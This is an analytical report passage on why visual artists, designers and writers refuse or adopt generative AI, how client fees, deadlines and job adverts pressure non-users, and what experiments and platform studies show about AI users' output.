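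*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) concludes that whether generative AI widens digital divides or helps poorer countries leapfrog ahead may depend on how well models perform across languages. If so, film-makers and musicians who work in English or Spanish would benefit sooner than those who work in Sepedi. However, the study covers users in general rather than creative workers in particular, and pictures and instrumental music depend less on language than novels do.

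Creative workers outside the richest countries also object to AI. Jiang and colleagues cite a survey of Latin American publishing in which workers resisted adoption more than their bosses did.

### Why visual artists refuse

Jiang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the most detailed survey of artists who refuse generative AI. They recruited 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They found 35 through flyers at a convention for professional artists or through artists they trusted. The other 343 came through social media and online communities, and had to provide evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio, before receiving a personal link to the survey. This kept out impostors, but artists with strong opinions may still have been the most likely to take part.

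Most respondents never used generative AI in their work, and 92% strongly disliked it. Nearly all must have known what it produces, since 45% came across AI-generated images in their practice every day and only 6% never did.

Artists gave their reasons in their own words, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how many held each view. Some objected to AI models being trained without permission, and others had found the results too poor to use. One illustrator stopped using Adobe's software entirely, fearing that the company would train models on a client's work. Several respondents also worried about other artists, including younger ones who were giving up because they saw no future in art.

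Refusing to use AI takes some effort, because software companies have added it to programs that artists already use. An illustrator and graphic designer had not updated Photoshop "in ages" and had to keep switching off new features in other software. Clients had also sent generated pictures to a 3D artist who doesn't use image generators, as a starting point for the work.

Some of the artists who used AI limited it to tasks such as transcribing meetings. Only a handful chose to use image tools, for example to extend a picture in Photoshop. Artists who had used AI had often felt pressure from an employer or had a client who used it, so a survey that correctly counts them as adopters doesn't show whether they wanted to use it.

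Jiang and colleagues do not claim that their results represent all professional visual artists. About 90% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Canada or Europe, and the survey was in English. The recruitment also favoured opponents of AI. Adobe's sample probably under-represents them, and only a quarter of its American illustrators were sceptical of AI or against it. The true share of sceptics and opponents is probably between the two surveys' figures, and even a quarter would be a lot of illustrators.

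### Refusing some uses and accepting others

The 15 queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* were less uniformly hostile to generative AI. The researchers invited people with positive or negative attitudes to take part, and interviewed them in the United States between March and May 2024. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight had never used it, including one of the neutral artists, and one who liked it rarely used it. In this small group, at least, non-use is therefore a poor measure of opposition.

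Many of their objections concerned consent. One artist worried that a company might train on pictures from a blog the artist had forgotten since 2013, and didn't trust companies to honor opt-out requests. Another thought that asking artists for permission would make the technology much more ethical, but still feared that people would use models trained on her work to make degrading images. Licensed training data might therefore win over some artists but not others.

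Others objected to what AI does to art and to the people who make it. Several interviewees gave their work away as presents and valued making it as much as the result. They also expected managers to use AI to cut jobs or shorten deadlines. Some were relaxed about private or non-commercial use, such as a friend making a picture for a birthday card, because nobody loses a job over it.

Interviewees set different limits on AI. A science-fiction writer would never use it to write her stories, but had used it to look things up and edit her pitch letters. A fan-fiction writer and embroiderer felt guilty about asking a chatbot to explain a technical concept. Another artist stopped putting work online and now shows it only in person, which keeps it away from companies that collect training data but also hides it from potential customers. An illustrator who gets most of her commissions through an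 online portfolio could hardly do the same.

People with similar objections can also become committed users. *Navigating the automation of the arts* (Frątczak, Ochu and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 artists, curators and organisers in Britain in 2022 and 2023, all of whom worked with AI. Many criticised its environmental impact, its biases and big technology companies' pursuit of profit. Most did not want to automate their art completely, and some chose tools and data that suited their principles. One sound artist trained a model on her own recordings so that she knew everything that had gone into it. Another artist adapted partly open-source speech software, with help from the company behind it.

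Training one's own model is a third option besides refusing AI and accepting a standard commercial product. But it takes technical skill and time, and an illustrator with a cover due in a few days is unlikely to do it. It may also have been more attractive in 2022, when the commercial tools were much worse.

### What separates users from non-users

Asking non-users for their reasons cannot show what stops them, because users may have the same concerns. If half of non-users and half of users complain about the price, price alone doesn't explain who adopts generative AI.

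*AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026) avoided this problem by giving users and non-users the same list of barriers, from which they could choose several. It surveyed 443 designers from at least 43 countries and regions between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 359 said they used AI tools and 84 said they did not. AI tools included both standalone generators and AI features in ordinary design software.

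| Barrier | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Low perceived usefulness | 16.4% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy or reliability | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| Cost | 37.6% | 23.8% |
| Lack of awareness | 25.9% | 22.6% |
| Ethical concerns | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Difficulty of use | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| Poor fit with workflow | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| Organisational constraints | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| Job security | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| Other | 15.3% | 14.3% |

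Only the difference in perceived usefulness was statistically significant after Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami adjusted for the number of comparisons. The adjustment matters because, with ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant even if the groups do not differ. Without the adjustment, the differences in cost and job security would also have counted as significant. Unexpectedly, more users than non-users named each of these.

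Most surprisingly, 82% of the 103 designers who named ethical concerns used AI, compared with 81% of the whole sample, so ethical concern barely predicted who used it. Some designers may still refuse on principle, since a slightly uneasy designer and one who would give up a job over the issue would both have ticked the same box. The group of non-users is also small enough that the true gap could be about ten percentage points in either direction.

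The answers about cost need similar care. A designer who has reached the limits of a free plan knows what the paid one costs, while someone who has never tried the tools may have no reason to find out. Cost could therefore be keeping some people out even though users complain about it more. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because non-users saw the list early, while users saw it after detailed questions about AI in each stage of their work.

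Doubt about usefulness is a separate reason for not using AI, distinct from inability or refusal. A furniture designer may be able to afford the tools and have no moral objection to them, but not see how they would improve a chair. Judgements about usefulness seem to depend on the task, even among users. In the whole sample, 72% used AI for research and exploration at the start of a project, but only 41% used it to test and refine the final design. These judgements can also go out of date, since someone who found an image generator useless two years ago may be wrong about the current ones.

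Even so, about 60% of the non-users did not name low usefulness, so no single reason explains them all. The findings also may not apply to illustrators. More than half the respondents were product or industrial designers, only 9% were graphic designers, and 60% were in their twenties. Illustrators have seen image generators imitate their pictures and may have more reason to object than product designers do.

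Nearly half the sample (47%) lived in Iran, making this one of the few large surveys of creative workers centred outside North America and Europe. The survey shows that AI use can be common in such a group, but it doesn't measure how common it is among Iranian designers in general. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami recruited through LinkedIn, Facebook, Telegram and their own contacts, and used an English questionnaire, so they too probably missed designers with poor internet access or little English.

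### Disabled and LGBTQ+ artists

Generative AI can make some kinds of art more accessible. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* summarises research on disabled artists who used it to work in new media and to help with secondary tasks such as writing. For instance, an artist who can't hold a brush for long might use it to try out a composition before using their limited strength to paint. The artists in that research also decided when not to use AI, based on their ethical values.

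Image generators could also threaten work that suits many disabled people. Artists can often work from home, at their own pace and without a salaried job, which may make art a more accessible career for disabled people and for those who face discrimination from employers. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue that image generators could harm these groups disproportionately. About two-thirds of their respondents were LGBTQ+ and many were disabled, but the survey spread through social networks, so it can't show how common either group is among artists.

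Both arguments can be true of the same person. An illustrator with chronic pain might finish drawings more easily with AI and still lose commissions because clients generate their own images. If she refuses to use AI on principle, she gives up that help and still loses the work. Shorter deadlines would be especially hard on someone whose illness limits how many hours she can work in a day.

There is no reliable estimate of either the benefit or the harm. AI helps some disabled artists, but that doesn't mean disabled artists in general support it. Disabled Americans view AI more negatively than non-disabled people do, and four of the 15 queer artists, who were mostly critical of AI, were disabled.

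### Who can afford to refuse?

Once a client requires AI, the cost of refusing depends on whether the artist can turn down the job.

Some of the people Frątczak and colleagues interviewed had income from outside their art, which gave them more freedom to criticise AI. Only one of the 15 queer artists lived mainly from art. These artists could refuse AI and still pay their rent, so their choices are a poor guide to whether a full-time illustrator can afford to refuse it.

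The survey by Jiang and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because most of its respondents made their living mainly from art and still didn't use generative AI. But artists who had already left the profession, or had reluctantly started to use AI, may have been less likely to answer. The researchers asked about income but do not report whether poorer artists used AI more, which would be the most direct test of whether only better-off artists can afford to refuse it.

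Among respondents, 54% said AI had reduced their income, 75% said it had left them with less job security or a less stable clientele, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Refusing to use AI may not have caused these losses, since people who use AI also lose work to it, and the researchers do not compare users with non-users.

The artists' bargaining position also makes refusal harder. More than half (57%) said AI had reduced their individual power to negotiate, and only 12% belonged to a labour organisation. An animator and illustrator said encouragement to use AI was so strong that it felt mandatory. A graphic designer was living on a single freelance contract, for work so specialised that a replacement designer would be hard to find, and put this down to luck.

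SNAAP found that creatives adopt AI more readily if they can "afford the risk," and the same may therefore be true of refusing it. An illustrator with only two clients will probably do whatever those clients want, which could mean using AI for an advertising agency and avoiding it for a publisher.

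## Do clients and employers now expect creative workers to use AI?

Most adverts for creative jobs still don't mention AI skills, although the share that do seems to be rising. Clients probably put more pressure on non-users through fees and deadlines than through explicit requirements. If a client halves an illustrator's fee because AI has supposedly made drawing quick, the client is in effect requiring her to use AI without asking her to.

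### Job adverts that ask for AI skills

Adobe compared American job adverts from September 2025 and April 2026 for creative professionals such as designers, video editors and photographers. The share that listed AI skills rose from 10% to 15%, while the total number of adverts rose from about 10,500 to 11,300.

These figures imply that about 1,050 adverts listed AI skills in September and 1,700 in April. The number that didn't list them rose slightly, from about 9,450 to 9,600. If the figures are right, employers asked for AI skills more often without offering fewer jobs to people who lack them.

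In April, 18% of adverts from mid-sized and large companies required AI skills, compared with 8% of those from small businesses and people working alone. The larger companies' share of all adverts also rose, from 64% to 69%. Given the ten-point gap, that shift would raise the overall share of adverts requiring AI skills by only about half a percentage point, so it can't explain most of the increase.

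A change in Adobe's data might explain the increase it reported in the share of adverts listing AI skills. The September adverts came from the job site Indeed and from Behance and Dribbble, two sites where designers show their work. Indeed then changed its policy, and Adobe switched to adverts collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. If 10% of adverts in the first collection and 15% in the second listed AI skills in both months, Adobe would have found the same increase even though no employer had changed its demands. Collecting a single month's adverts from both the original sites and Revelio would have revealed such a difference, but Adobe doesn't report doing so.

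The 8% growth in creative jobs has the same weakness. Adobe picked out the creative jobs from larger collections of adverts, which shrank from about 28,000 to 25,000. Revelio's collection may contain a different mix of jobs.

Adobe's own staff carried out the analysis, and the company sells generative AI tools, so it benefits if designers believe they need AI skills to get hired. However, Adobe points out that 85% of adverts don't explicitly require AI skills, and that an advert is not the same as a hire. The April figures are more reliable than the trend because they come from a single source. An independent count of adverts on the same sites over several years would be much better evidence of a trend.

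Even an accurate count of adverts would not fully measure what employers want. Adobe counted an advert if its required skills matched a list of terms related to generative AI. This would miss an art director who only brings up AI at the interview. It would also count an advert that puts AI at the end of a long list of desired skills, even though an applicant with an excellent portfolio could probably ignore that requirement.

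In Adobe's breakdown by job, graphic designers account for 11% of the adverts that require AI skills, video editors for 10%, and designers of apps and websites for 8%. These figures don't show what share of each job's adverts require AI skills, so graphic designers may top the list just because companies advertise for so many of them.

In an October 2025 Adobe survey of people training for creative work, 77% of the American respondents considered generative AI very or extremely important to their future careers, although only about a tenth of job adverts listed AI skills at the time. Some may have been thinking several years ahead, or of AI as a way to learn. But their belief could also change hiring by itself. If most applicants for a design job mention AI on their CVs, the employer can choose an AI user without having asked for one.

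Employers can also be choosier when jobs are scarce. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an analysis that found the United States had lost 200,000 creative and media jobs since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. This is consistent with Adobe's count, since a company may advertise only to replace someone who left, and adverts can rise for six months while employment falls over a longer period.

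Job adverts are a poor guide to what clients expect of freelancers, because freelancers usually learn this from an email or a phone call. Half of the working artists in NORC's American survey were self-employed in their main job.

### Fees that assume AI use

In 2023, a client asked a freelance writer in Japan to cut her agreed rate from 2 yen per character to 1 yen. The client argued that ChatGPT had made writing easy and that other people would do the job for less, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Just Use ChatGPT"... Japanese Freelance Writers Facing Wage Cuts*, which draws on the newspaper Asahi. The writer accepted the cut to keep the relationship friendly, and the client then asked for another on the next project. Writers had worried that AI would reduce the amount of work, but the union she consulted had not expected it to reduce fees.

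The client offered her half the money but didn't require her to use ChatGPT. The client may not have known whether ChatGPT could do the job, but the possibility that it could was enough to weaken her bargaining position.

In an invented example, an illustration job pays £600 and takes 20 hours, or £30 an hour. The client cuts the fee to £300, expecting AI to halve the work. An illustrator who doesn't use AI still needs 20 hours and now earns £15 an hour. One who uses it and finishes in 10 hours still earns £30 an hour. A third uses it but needs 14 hours because she has to correct the results, so she earns about £21 an hour.

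The table adds a smaller cut, to £450, for comparison.

| Fee for the job | No AI, 20 hours | AI with corrections, 14 hours | AI, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| £600 | £30 an hour | £43 an hour | £60 an hour |
| £450 | £22.50 an hour | £32 an hour | £45 an hour |
| £300 | £15 an hour | £21 an hour | £30 an hour |

If the client cuts the fee by a share *f* and AI cuts the hours by a share *s*, hourly pay changes by a factor of (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*). It rises only if AI saves a larger share of the hours than the client cuts from the fee. The illustrator who needs 14 hours saves 30% of her time but loses half of her fee, so she earns less per hour than she did before she had the tools, though still more than the non-user.

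Hourly pay also differs from income. All three illustrators receive £300 for this job. The fastest has 10 hours to spare, but she needs a second commission to get back to £600. If she can't find one, she has lost as much money as the non-user, though she has more free time.

Clients can change the volume or the deadline instead of the fee. Asking for twice as many pictures for £600 has the same effect on hourly pay as halving the fee. A shorter deadline can shut non-users out altogether. If the client still pays £600 but wants the pictures in two days, the non-user can't just accept a worse rate, because 20 hours of drawing don't fit into two normal working days. She has to turn the job down, work at night or deliver something rougher.

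The client in the example assumes that AI halves the work, which may be too optimistic. Amana, a Japanese company that produces images for advertisers, surveyed 400 marketing and creative staff at other companies. About three in four felt burdened at each stage of their work after their companies adopted AI, according to AdverTimes' *AI活用の壁は「選択」にあり 20代マーケ・クリエイティブ担当者の77.3％が苦手意識* (2026). Choosing was particularly difficult, and 77.3% of staff in their twenties lacked confidence in it. Amana has an interest in showing that companies struggle to make images without help, and people can feel burdened without working longer. Still, a client who has seen an image generator produce a good picture in a minute could easily underestimate how long it takes to choose the right one and fix it.

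### Shorter deadlines and tighter budgets

Advertising agencies and directors often have to pitch an idea for a campaign before they are hired. Creative professionals told Adobe that pitch deadlines had shrunk from weeks to days. One film director and producer has two or three days to prepare a pitch, including time to research the company and its previous campaigns. A chatbot may help with that research as much as an image generator helps with the pictures, so a director who uses AI for research but not for images might still keep up.

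Adobe found through interviews that some clients now expect faster pitches. It didn't measure deadlines or report how many interviewees had noticed a change, so the finding doesn't show how common this expectation is.

Clients also wanted work quickly before AI was common. For *Catering to clients* (2024), Nairn, Matthews and Fastnedge held five focus groups with advertising agency staff in Auckland, New Zealand, in November and December 2022. One participant complained that clients wanted work "faster and faster than ever" and for no money. ChatGPT had barely been released, so it can hardly have caused this pressure.

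Most participants expected AI to make this pressure worse. One imagined a client refusing to pay for many hours of work that the agency could now "bash out" in an hour. At another agency, participants thought clients would no longer spend $50,000 on a photo shoot if they considered an AI mock-up good enough. These predictions match what some creative workers have since reported. But the earlier complaint shows that AI doesn't account for all of today's short deadlines and low fees.

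Half of 152 self-employed creatives surveyed named cuts to client budgets as the biggest harm to their work in 2025, according to Communicate's *Creative freelancers report rising stress as AI anxiety and budget cuts bite*. Some of those clients may have expected AI to make the work cheaper. Others may have run short of money and used AI as a convenient argument for paying less, and freelancers can't easily tell which reason applies.

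Comparing what the same clients pay for different jobs would help separate these causes. If storyboard prices fell much more than location photography prices, AI would be a more likely explanation than a general budget cut.

Surveys of how creatives feel about AI are weaker evidence of pressure. *The state of the creative industry 2026* (May, 2026) reports that 86% of 882 creative professionals used AI in their work, but only 10% considered its overall effect on the industry positive. May concludes that creatives adopt AI because they feel they have to. That could well be true of many, and some visual artists told Jiang and colleagues of similar pressure. But a designer could enjoy using AI to remove backgrounds and still worry about its effect on everyone's fees. Asking creatives what happened the last time they told a client they didn't use AI would be more informative.

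### Freelancers in Japan

The Freelance League of Japan surveyed creative workers online about AI in October 2025 and received 24,991 responses. According to IntelliNews' *Japanese artist earnings drop as generative AI rises* (2026), 54% of respondents were illustrators, 15% were manga artists and 7.5% were authors or scriptwriters.

About 12% said that generative AI had reduced their income over the past year. Of all respondents, 9.3% reported losing between 10% and 50% of their income, and 2.7%, or nearly 700 people, reported losing more than half.

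Many respondents described clients who wanted faster work for less money, but two articles that rely on the Japan Times differ on whether these clients demanded AI use or assumed it. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that they often required AI tools, while IntelliNews reports that they assumed artists should be using AI to speed up the work. A non-user could satisfy a client who only assumes AI use by working longer hours for the same fee, but not one who insists on it. Neither article gives the number of respondents who had such clients.

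The survey also suggests that most non-users had not suffered large income losses from AI by late 2025. Nearly 63% of respondents neither used generative AI nor intended to. Even if everyone in the 12% who lost income belonged to this group, fewer than one in five of the group would have lost 10% or more. The actual proportion was probably lower, since the losses were probably spread across users and non-users.

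These percentages may not hold for Japanese creatives in general. Artists who had lost work to AI had more reason to answer, which would exaggerate the losses, but those who had already given up creative work were probably less likely to take part. Respondents also had to judge for themselves why their income had fallen. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat" to their livelihood* that 88.6% of them saw generative AI as a serious threat to their livelihood, and someone who already fears AI may blame it when a client stops getting in touch for another reason.

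In June and July 2026, Rengo, Japan's largest trade union confederation, surveyed 1,000 freelancers in all kinds of work about their working lives. Because of this broad subject, the survey is less likely to have attracted people because of their views on AI. Freelancers in creative jobs were the most likely to say that generative AI was already affecting their field, according to AdverTimes, but those effects could be anything from a halved fee to a useful new tool.

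A later survey found that losses were more common. In March and April 2026, the newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association surveyed about 300 Japanese creators, including illustrators and designers, and 22% said generative AI had reduced their income in the past year. The main reason was that companies were placing fewer orders, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. Lost orders may therefore have reduced these creators' income more than lower fees and tighter deadlines did. The increase from 12% to 22% could reflect six months of improvement in image models, but the two surveys also reached different people.

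### AI-made briefs and repair work

Some clients use AI themselves before they hire anyone, and put the generated images in the brief that explains what they want. In a 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Illustrators, 62% of respondents had received AI-generated images in briefs or mood boards, and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw such images, according to 李's report for the Beijing News.

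A café owner who can't draw or easily describe the mural she wants could show the illustrator a rough AI-generated image, which might save a round of sketches. But the image can also settle the composition, colours and mood before the illustrator has had a chance to suggest anything. Many illustrators regard those decisions as the most valuable part of their job.

AI-generated images may also change what clients expect a first draft to look like. A pencil sketch is obviously unfinished, so clients can discuss the idea without worrying about the details. Next to a glossy generated image, the same sketch can look like poor work. An illustrator may then have to spend hours, often unpaid, polishing drafts that the client will reject.

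Repair work involves a similar misunderstanding about how much is left to do. Suppose a company generates a mascot it likes, but the mascot has a different number of buttons in every picture. The company thinks the picture is nearly finished and offers an illustrator £100 to tidy it up. If three hours of corrections are enough, she earns about £33 an hour. But she may find that she can't use the picture and has to redraw the mascot from scratch so that it looks the same from every angle. That might take ten hours, in which case she earns £10 an hour.

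An illustrator can repair AI-generated images without using AI herself. A client may lack her ability to draw a convincing hand, so repairs could bring non-users some new commissions. However, someone who refuses to use AI because companies trained it on artists' work may not want to redraw its pictures either. She might also worry that a generated mascot resembles another artist's character and that she would be copying that character by redrawing it.

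The association's survey does not show that AI caused all the pressure on its members. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reports that the survey also found tighter budgets, and the association points to the weak economy.

### Clients who forbid AI in finished work

Clients may want faster work without wanting AI in the result. An art director told Adobe that her team isn't allowed to use AI to generate people for final adverts, but can use it for storyboards and mock-ups. Adobe describes this as a rule against AI in final work, which is broader than what she said. Another art director's company allows AI in final work only if the model was trained ethically and the results don't infringe copyright.

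Legal risk is an obvious reason for such rules. In Adobe's survey, 57% of British creative professionals were concerned about infringing copyright or trademarks when they used AI output. The risk of a lawsuit is higher for a billboard advert that accidentally resembles someone else's photograph than for a storyboard that may never leave the office.

A client's ban on AI in the finished work gives non-users only limited protection, because it doesn't cover earlier stages such as pitching. An agency that refuses to use AI might be ideally suited to making an advert without it, but it first has to win the pitch, perhaps in three days, against agencies that generate their storyboards with AI. A photographer who works only on the final images is in a better position, because the ban covers her whole job.

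The evidence is thinner for other trades than for advertising. In games, company AI policies often leave the decision to the artist or the team. In Poliigon's survey of 3D artists, many of whose skills are used in games, few companies banned AI outright. But artists at companies with no restrictions may still be free not to use it.

In a 2024 study of new technology in the content industries, *コンテンツ産業における先端的技術活用に関する調査*, Japan's economy ministry (METI) listed unclear legal risks and technical hurdles among the reasons games, anime and advertising companies were slow to adopt generative AI commercially. The ministry did its research between October 2023 and March 2024, so companies may have become more confident since.

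Film-makers can face opposite expectations about AI from different clients and funders. One director of commercials has to prepare pitches in two or three days. Carter and colleagues heard in New Zealand that some film funders ask applicants about AI use. A director who makes commercials to support her documentaries might therefore need AI to meet pitch deadlines, and have to account for using it when she applies for documentary funding.

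In publishing, a rule that allows AI only in early drafts would be harder to apply to text than to pictures. An illustrator can generate a rough composition, put it aside and paint the cover by hand. But a novelist's first draft gradually turns into the finished book, and nobody can easily tell which sentences came from a chatbot. One AI-generated novel won the grand prize in a Japanese literary contest, but its book publication and manga adaptation were cancelled, according to the games site Automaton.

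Readers and other artists can also punish creative workers for using AI, or for appearing to. In the Freelance League's survey, 14.5% of respondents had suffered reputational damage, ranging from online harassment to false accusations of using AI, according to IntelliNews. One novelist spoke of "witch hunts". A client could set a manga artist's fee on the assumption that she uses AI, even if using it would lose her readers.

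## Do creative workers who use AI do better than those who do not?

Creative workers who use generative AI generally produce more than those who don't, and it improves the work of weaker writers in particular. It is much less clear that users earn more. Non-users may fall behind even if users don't earn more, because users could be keeping their incomes steady with jobs that non-users have lost.

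Competition from AI users harms non-users only if the users' extra output or higher quality wins them work. Most of the research measures how much people produce or how good it is, and very little measures who gets hired.

### Weaker writers gain most from AI's ideas

The best-known experiment on AI and creative writing used GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

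Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned writers to have access to no AI ideas, one idea or five. Access to one idea raised the stories' novelty by 5.4% and their usefulness by 3.7%, while access to five raised novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its readers and how likely it was to become a published book. Because the assignment was random, the gains can't be due to better writers choosing to use AI. The writers rated their own stories no higher with AI than without it, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to whether AI improves their work.

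Before writing, each person took a quick creativity test that involved listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Among people who did badly on the test, access to five AI-generated ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%, and raters considered the stories up to 26.6% better written. Access made hardly any difference to the people with the highest scores, whose stories were already good, so the two groups were roughly level when they had AI.

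In an invented example, two writers' stories score 40 and 80 out of 100. AI adds 20 points to the weaker writer's score and 5 to the stronger one's.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker writer | 40 | 60 |
| Stronger writer | 80 | 85 |

If AI raises a weaker writer's score from 40 to 60 and a stronger writer's from 80 to 85, the gap between them falls from 40 points to 25. But another writer who scores 40 and doesn't use AI is now 20 points behind the weaker writer, whose score she used to match. AI can therefore make users more equal while opening a gap between users and non-users. A strong writer who scores 80 and refuses AI is only 5 points behind an equal who uses it, though her lead over the weaker writer has halved from 40 points to 20.

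How much this matters depends on the client. A shop that needs product descriptions scoring at least 55 points could previously hire only the stronger writer. Now it can also hire the weaker one, if she uses AI, and probably pay less. A magazine that needs 75 points still has to hire a strong writer, with or without AI. A publisher that always picks the best applicant will choose a writer who scores 85 over one who scores 80, so a non-user could lose the whole job because of a small disadvantage.

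The experiment is weak evidence about professionals. Doshi and Hauser did not select people for their writing skill or pay them extra for good stories, and eight-sentence stories are too short to test whether someone can sustain a plot through a 300-page book.

### What newer models changed

In the 2024 experiment, stories by writers with access to AI were more alike than stories by writers without it, which could give non-users some advantage. If AI gives half the entrants to a competition the same twist, a writer with a different one should stand out.

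That advantage now looks less certain. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with story plots from a model instructed to write as ten different characters. The resulting stories were as varied as those by people working without AI. Much of the sameness seems to come from everyone using a model in the same way, which a careful user can avoid.

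Newer models also require less human help. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories from AI-only groups got higher creativity ratings than those from human or mixed groups. However, the AI-only groups' stories became more alike over successive rounds, while the mixed groups ended up with the most varied stories.

Trained writers' advantage over AI has also shrunk. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts programmes and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges, who didn't know which texts came from AI, preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked only from prompts. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62% of comparisons. Judges without literary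 training preferred the AI writing in both cases.

The buyer's taste therefore matters a great deal. A literary editor might have rejected the prompted models' work, but someone who needs text for a hotel website probably wouldn't have. The models are also well suited to imitation, because an established author's style is a fixed target, whereas a novelist has to find her own. Ghostwriters and brand copywriters do work closer to imitation, so they may be at greater risk.

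Nobody in this contest wrote with AI's help, so it is better evidence that clients might do without writers than that writers who use AI do better than those who don't. The contest may also affect how writers see themselves, since experts who learned that they had preferred the AI's writing lost confidence in their own taste.

### Tasks that reward skill

Professional skill remains useful when working with AI, at least for some tasks. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, gave the same image generator to 50 professional artists, who had worked in the visual arts for 22 years on average, and to 49 laypeople with similar levels of education. In one task, participants looked at a picture and described it in words so that the generator would reproduce it. In the other, they tried to generate an image as different from the picture as possible. Software measured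 how similar each image was to the picture, and the artists did better at both tasks.

This doesn't show that artists gain more from AI than laypeople do, because nobody did the tasks without it. Suppose an artist scores 90 and a layperson 20 when they copy a picture by hand, but 80 and 60 when they use an image generator. The artist's skill still helps her when she uses AI, but her lead has fallen from 70 points to 20.

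Eisenmann and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o write instructions for the image generator. GPT-4o matched the artists at copying and did slightly better on average in the creative task, but it never beat the best people. It is now an old model, so an artist's skill at writing instructions may already matter less than it did in the experiment.

Some evidence from online video suggests that skilled people gain more. In a study described by Carnegie Mellon University, high-ability creators who used generative AI also gained viewers for the videos they made without it. These creators tended to use AI in more varied and complex ways, such as synthesising voices. But some may have started using AI when their channels were already growing, and that growth would also have raised the views of their other videos.

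Experienced people don't always find the tools helpful. In *Fabula* (2026), 25 creatives tested a storytelling tool. Novices and people who had worked in film rated it highest for supporting their creativity, theatre makers rated it lowest, and experienced writers had mixed opinions. With so few people in each group, one or two enthusiasts could have changed the ranking.

These findings are compatible if AI helps weaker workers most when it supplies something they lack, such as a plot, while skilled workers keep more of their advantage when they have to choose among AI outputs and correct them. Someone who can't see that the legs of a generated horse bend the wrong way won't fix them. Anand and Idan's finding that people weak at checking a model's output gained little is consistent with this explanation, though their study covered education and knowledge work.

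### Artists before and after adoption

Experiments that randomly assign people to groups are good at isolating AI's effect, but they last minutes, while studies of art-sharing websites follow artists for months. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee used over four million artworks by more than 50,000 people, about 5,800 of whom had adopted image generators. They compared how the adopters' work changed with how other artists' work changed over the same period.

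Boston University's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* found that artists posted 50% more pictures in the month they adopted AI, or about seven extra for the average user. The following month they posted about 15 extra, and the increase later settled at around 25%. The share of views that led someone to mark a picture as a favourite also rose, from about 2% before adoption to about 3% six months after.

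Together, these two effects are large. An artist who posts 20 pictures a month, each with 100 views, would get 40 favourites at the old rate. With 25 pictures and the new rate, she would get 75, as long as each picture still got 100 views. But people have limited time to look at pictures, so views per picture could fall if many artists post more. Zhou and Lee also didn't measure income, and people can favourite a picture without paying for it.

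In a follow-up paper, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) studied 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023. They matched artists who adopted AI with non-adopters who had posted similar amounts and were similarly prominent, then looked for pictures whose subjects were unlike anything else on the site. After the first major image generator came out, adopters produced on average 2.2% more such pictures than non-adopters, but only because they posted more pictures overall. Had both groups posted the same number, adopters would have produced 2.1% fewer.

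AI users were ahead because they made more attempts. Suppose a non-user makes ten pictures, of which two are original, while a user makes twenty, of which three are. The user has more original pictures, but each one she makes is less likely to be original. That lower chance matters to a publisher who wants a single cover, unless the user can recognise her three original pictures and show only those.

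AI also seems to have made adopters more equal. The top 10% of them produced nearly 35% of the most unusual pictures before image generators arrived and about 23% by the end of 2023. Among non-adopters, the top 10% produced more than 30% throughout. The artists who had previously explored the narrowest range of subjects raised their output the most, while those who had explored the widest range hardly changed theirs.

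Following people over time doesn't remove every alternative explanation. A newly enthusiastic artist might post more and try an image generator in the same month, even if the generator contributes nothing. Zhou and Lee tested for this and found no sign that it explained their results. Zhou and colleagues still describe their findings as suggestive rather than as proof, and the site they studied caters mainly to hobbyists, who can post 25% more pictures without having to find buyers for them as professionals do.

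Both studies are also becoming dated, because they cover the first generation of popular image generators, which offered much less control over a picture than current ones do. Newer tools may increase output more, but everyone who adopts them would gain, including the clients of workers who don't use AI.

### What happened to the artists who did not adopt

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* tests more directly whether AI harms non-users. It covers Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art, and follows the majority of established creators who didn't adopt AI as a main tool. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators posted significantly less. Their posts also attracted fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like. The study attributes the drop in posting to both this loss of attention and direct competition.

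Bookmarks are a better indicator of an illustrator's income than posts are, because some of the people who bookmark her work may become paying customers. But we can't tell from a fall in bookmarks where the viewers went. Some may have switched to pictures by rivals who use AI. Others may have started generating their own pictures, and the illustrator would have lost those viewers even if she had adopted AI.

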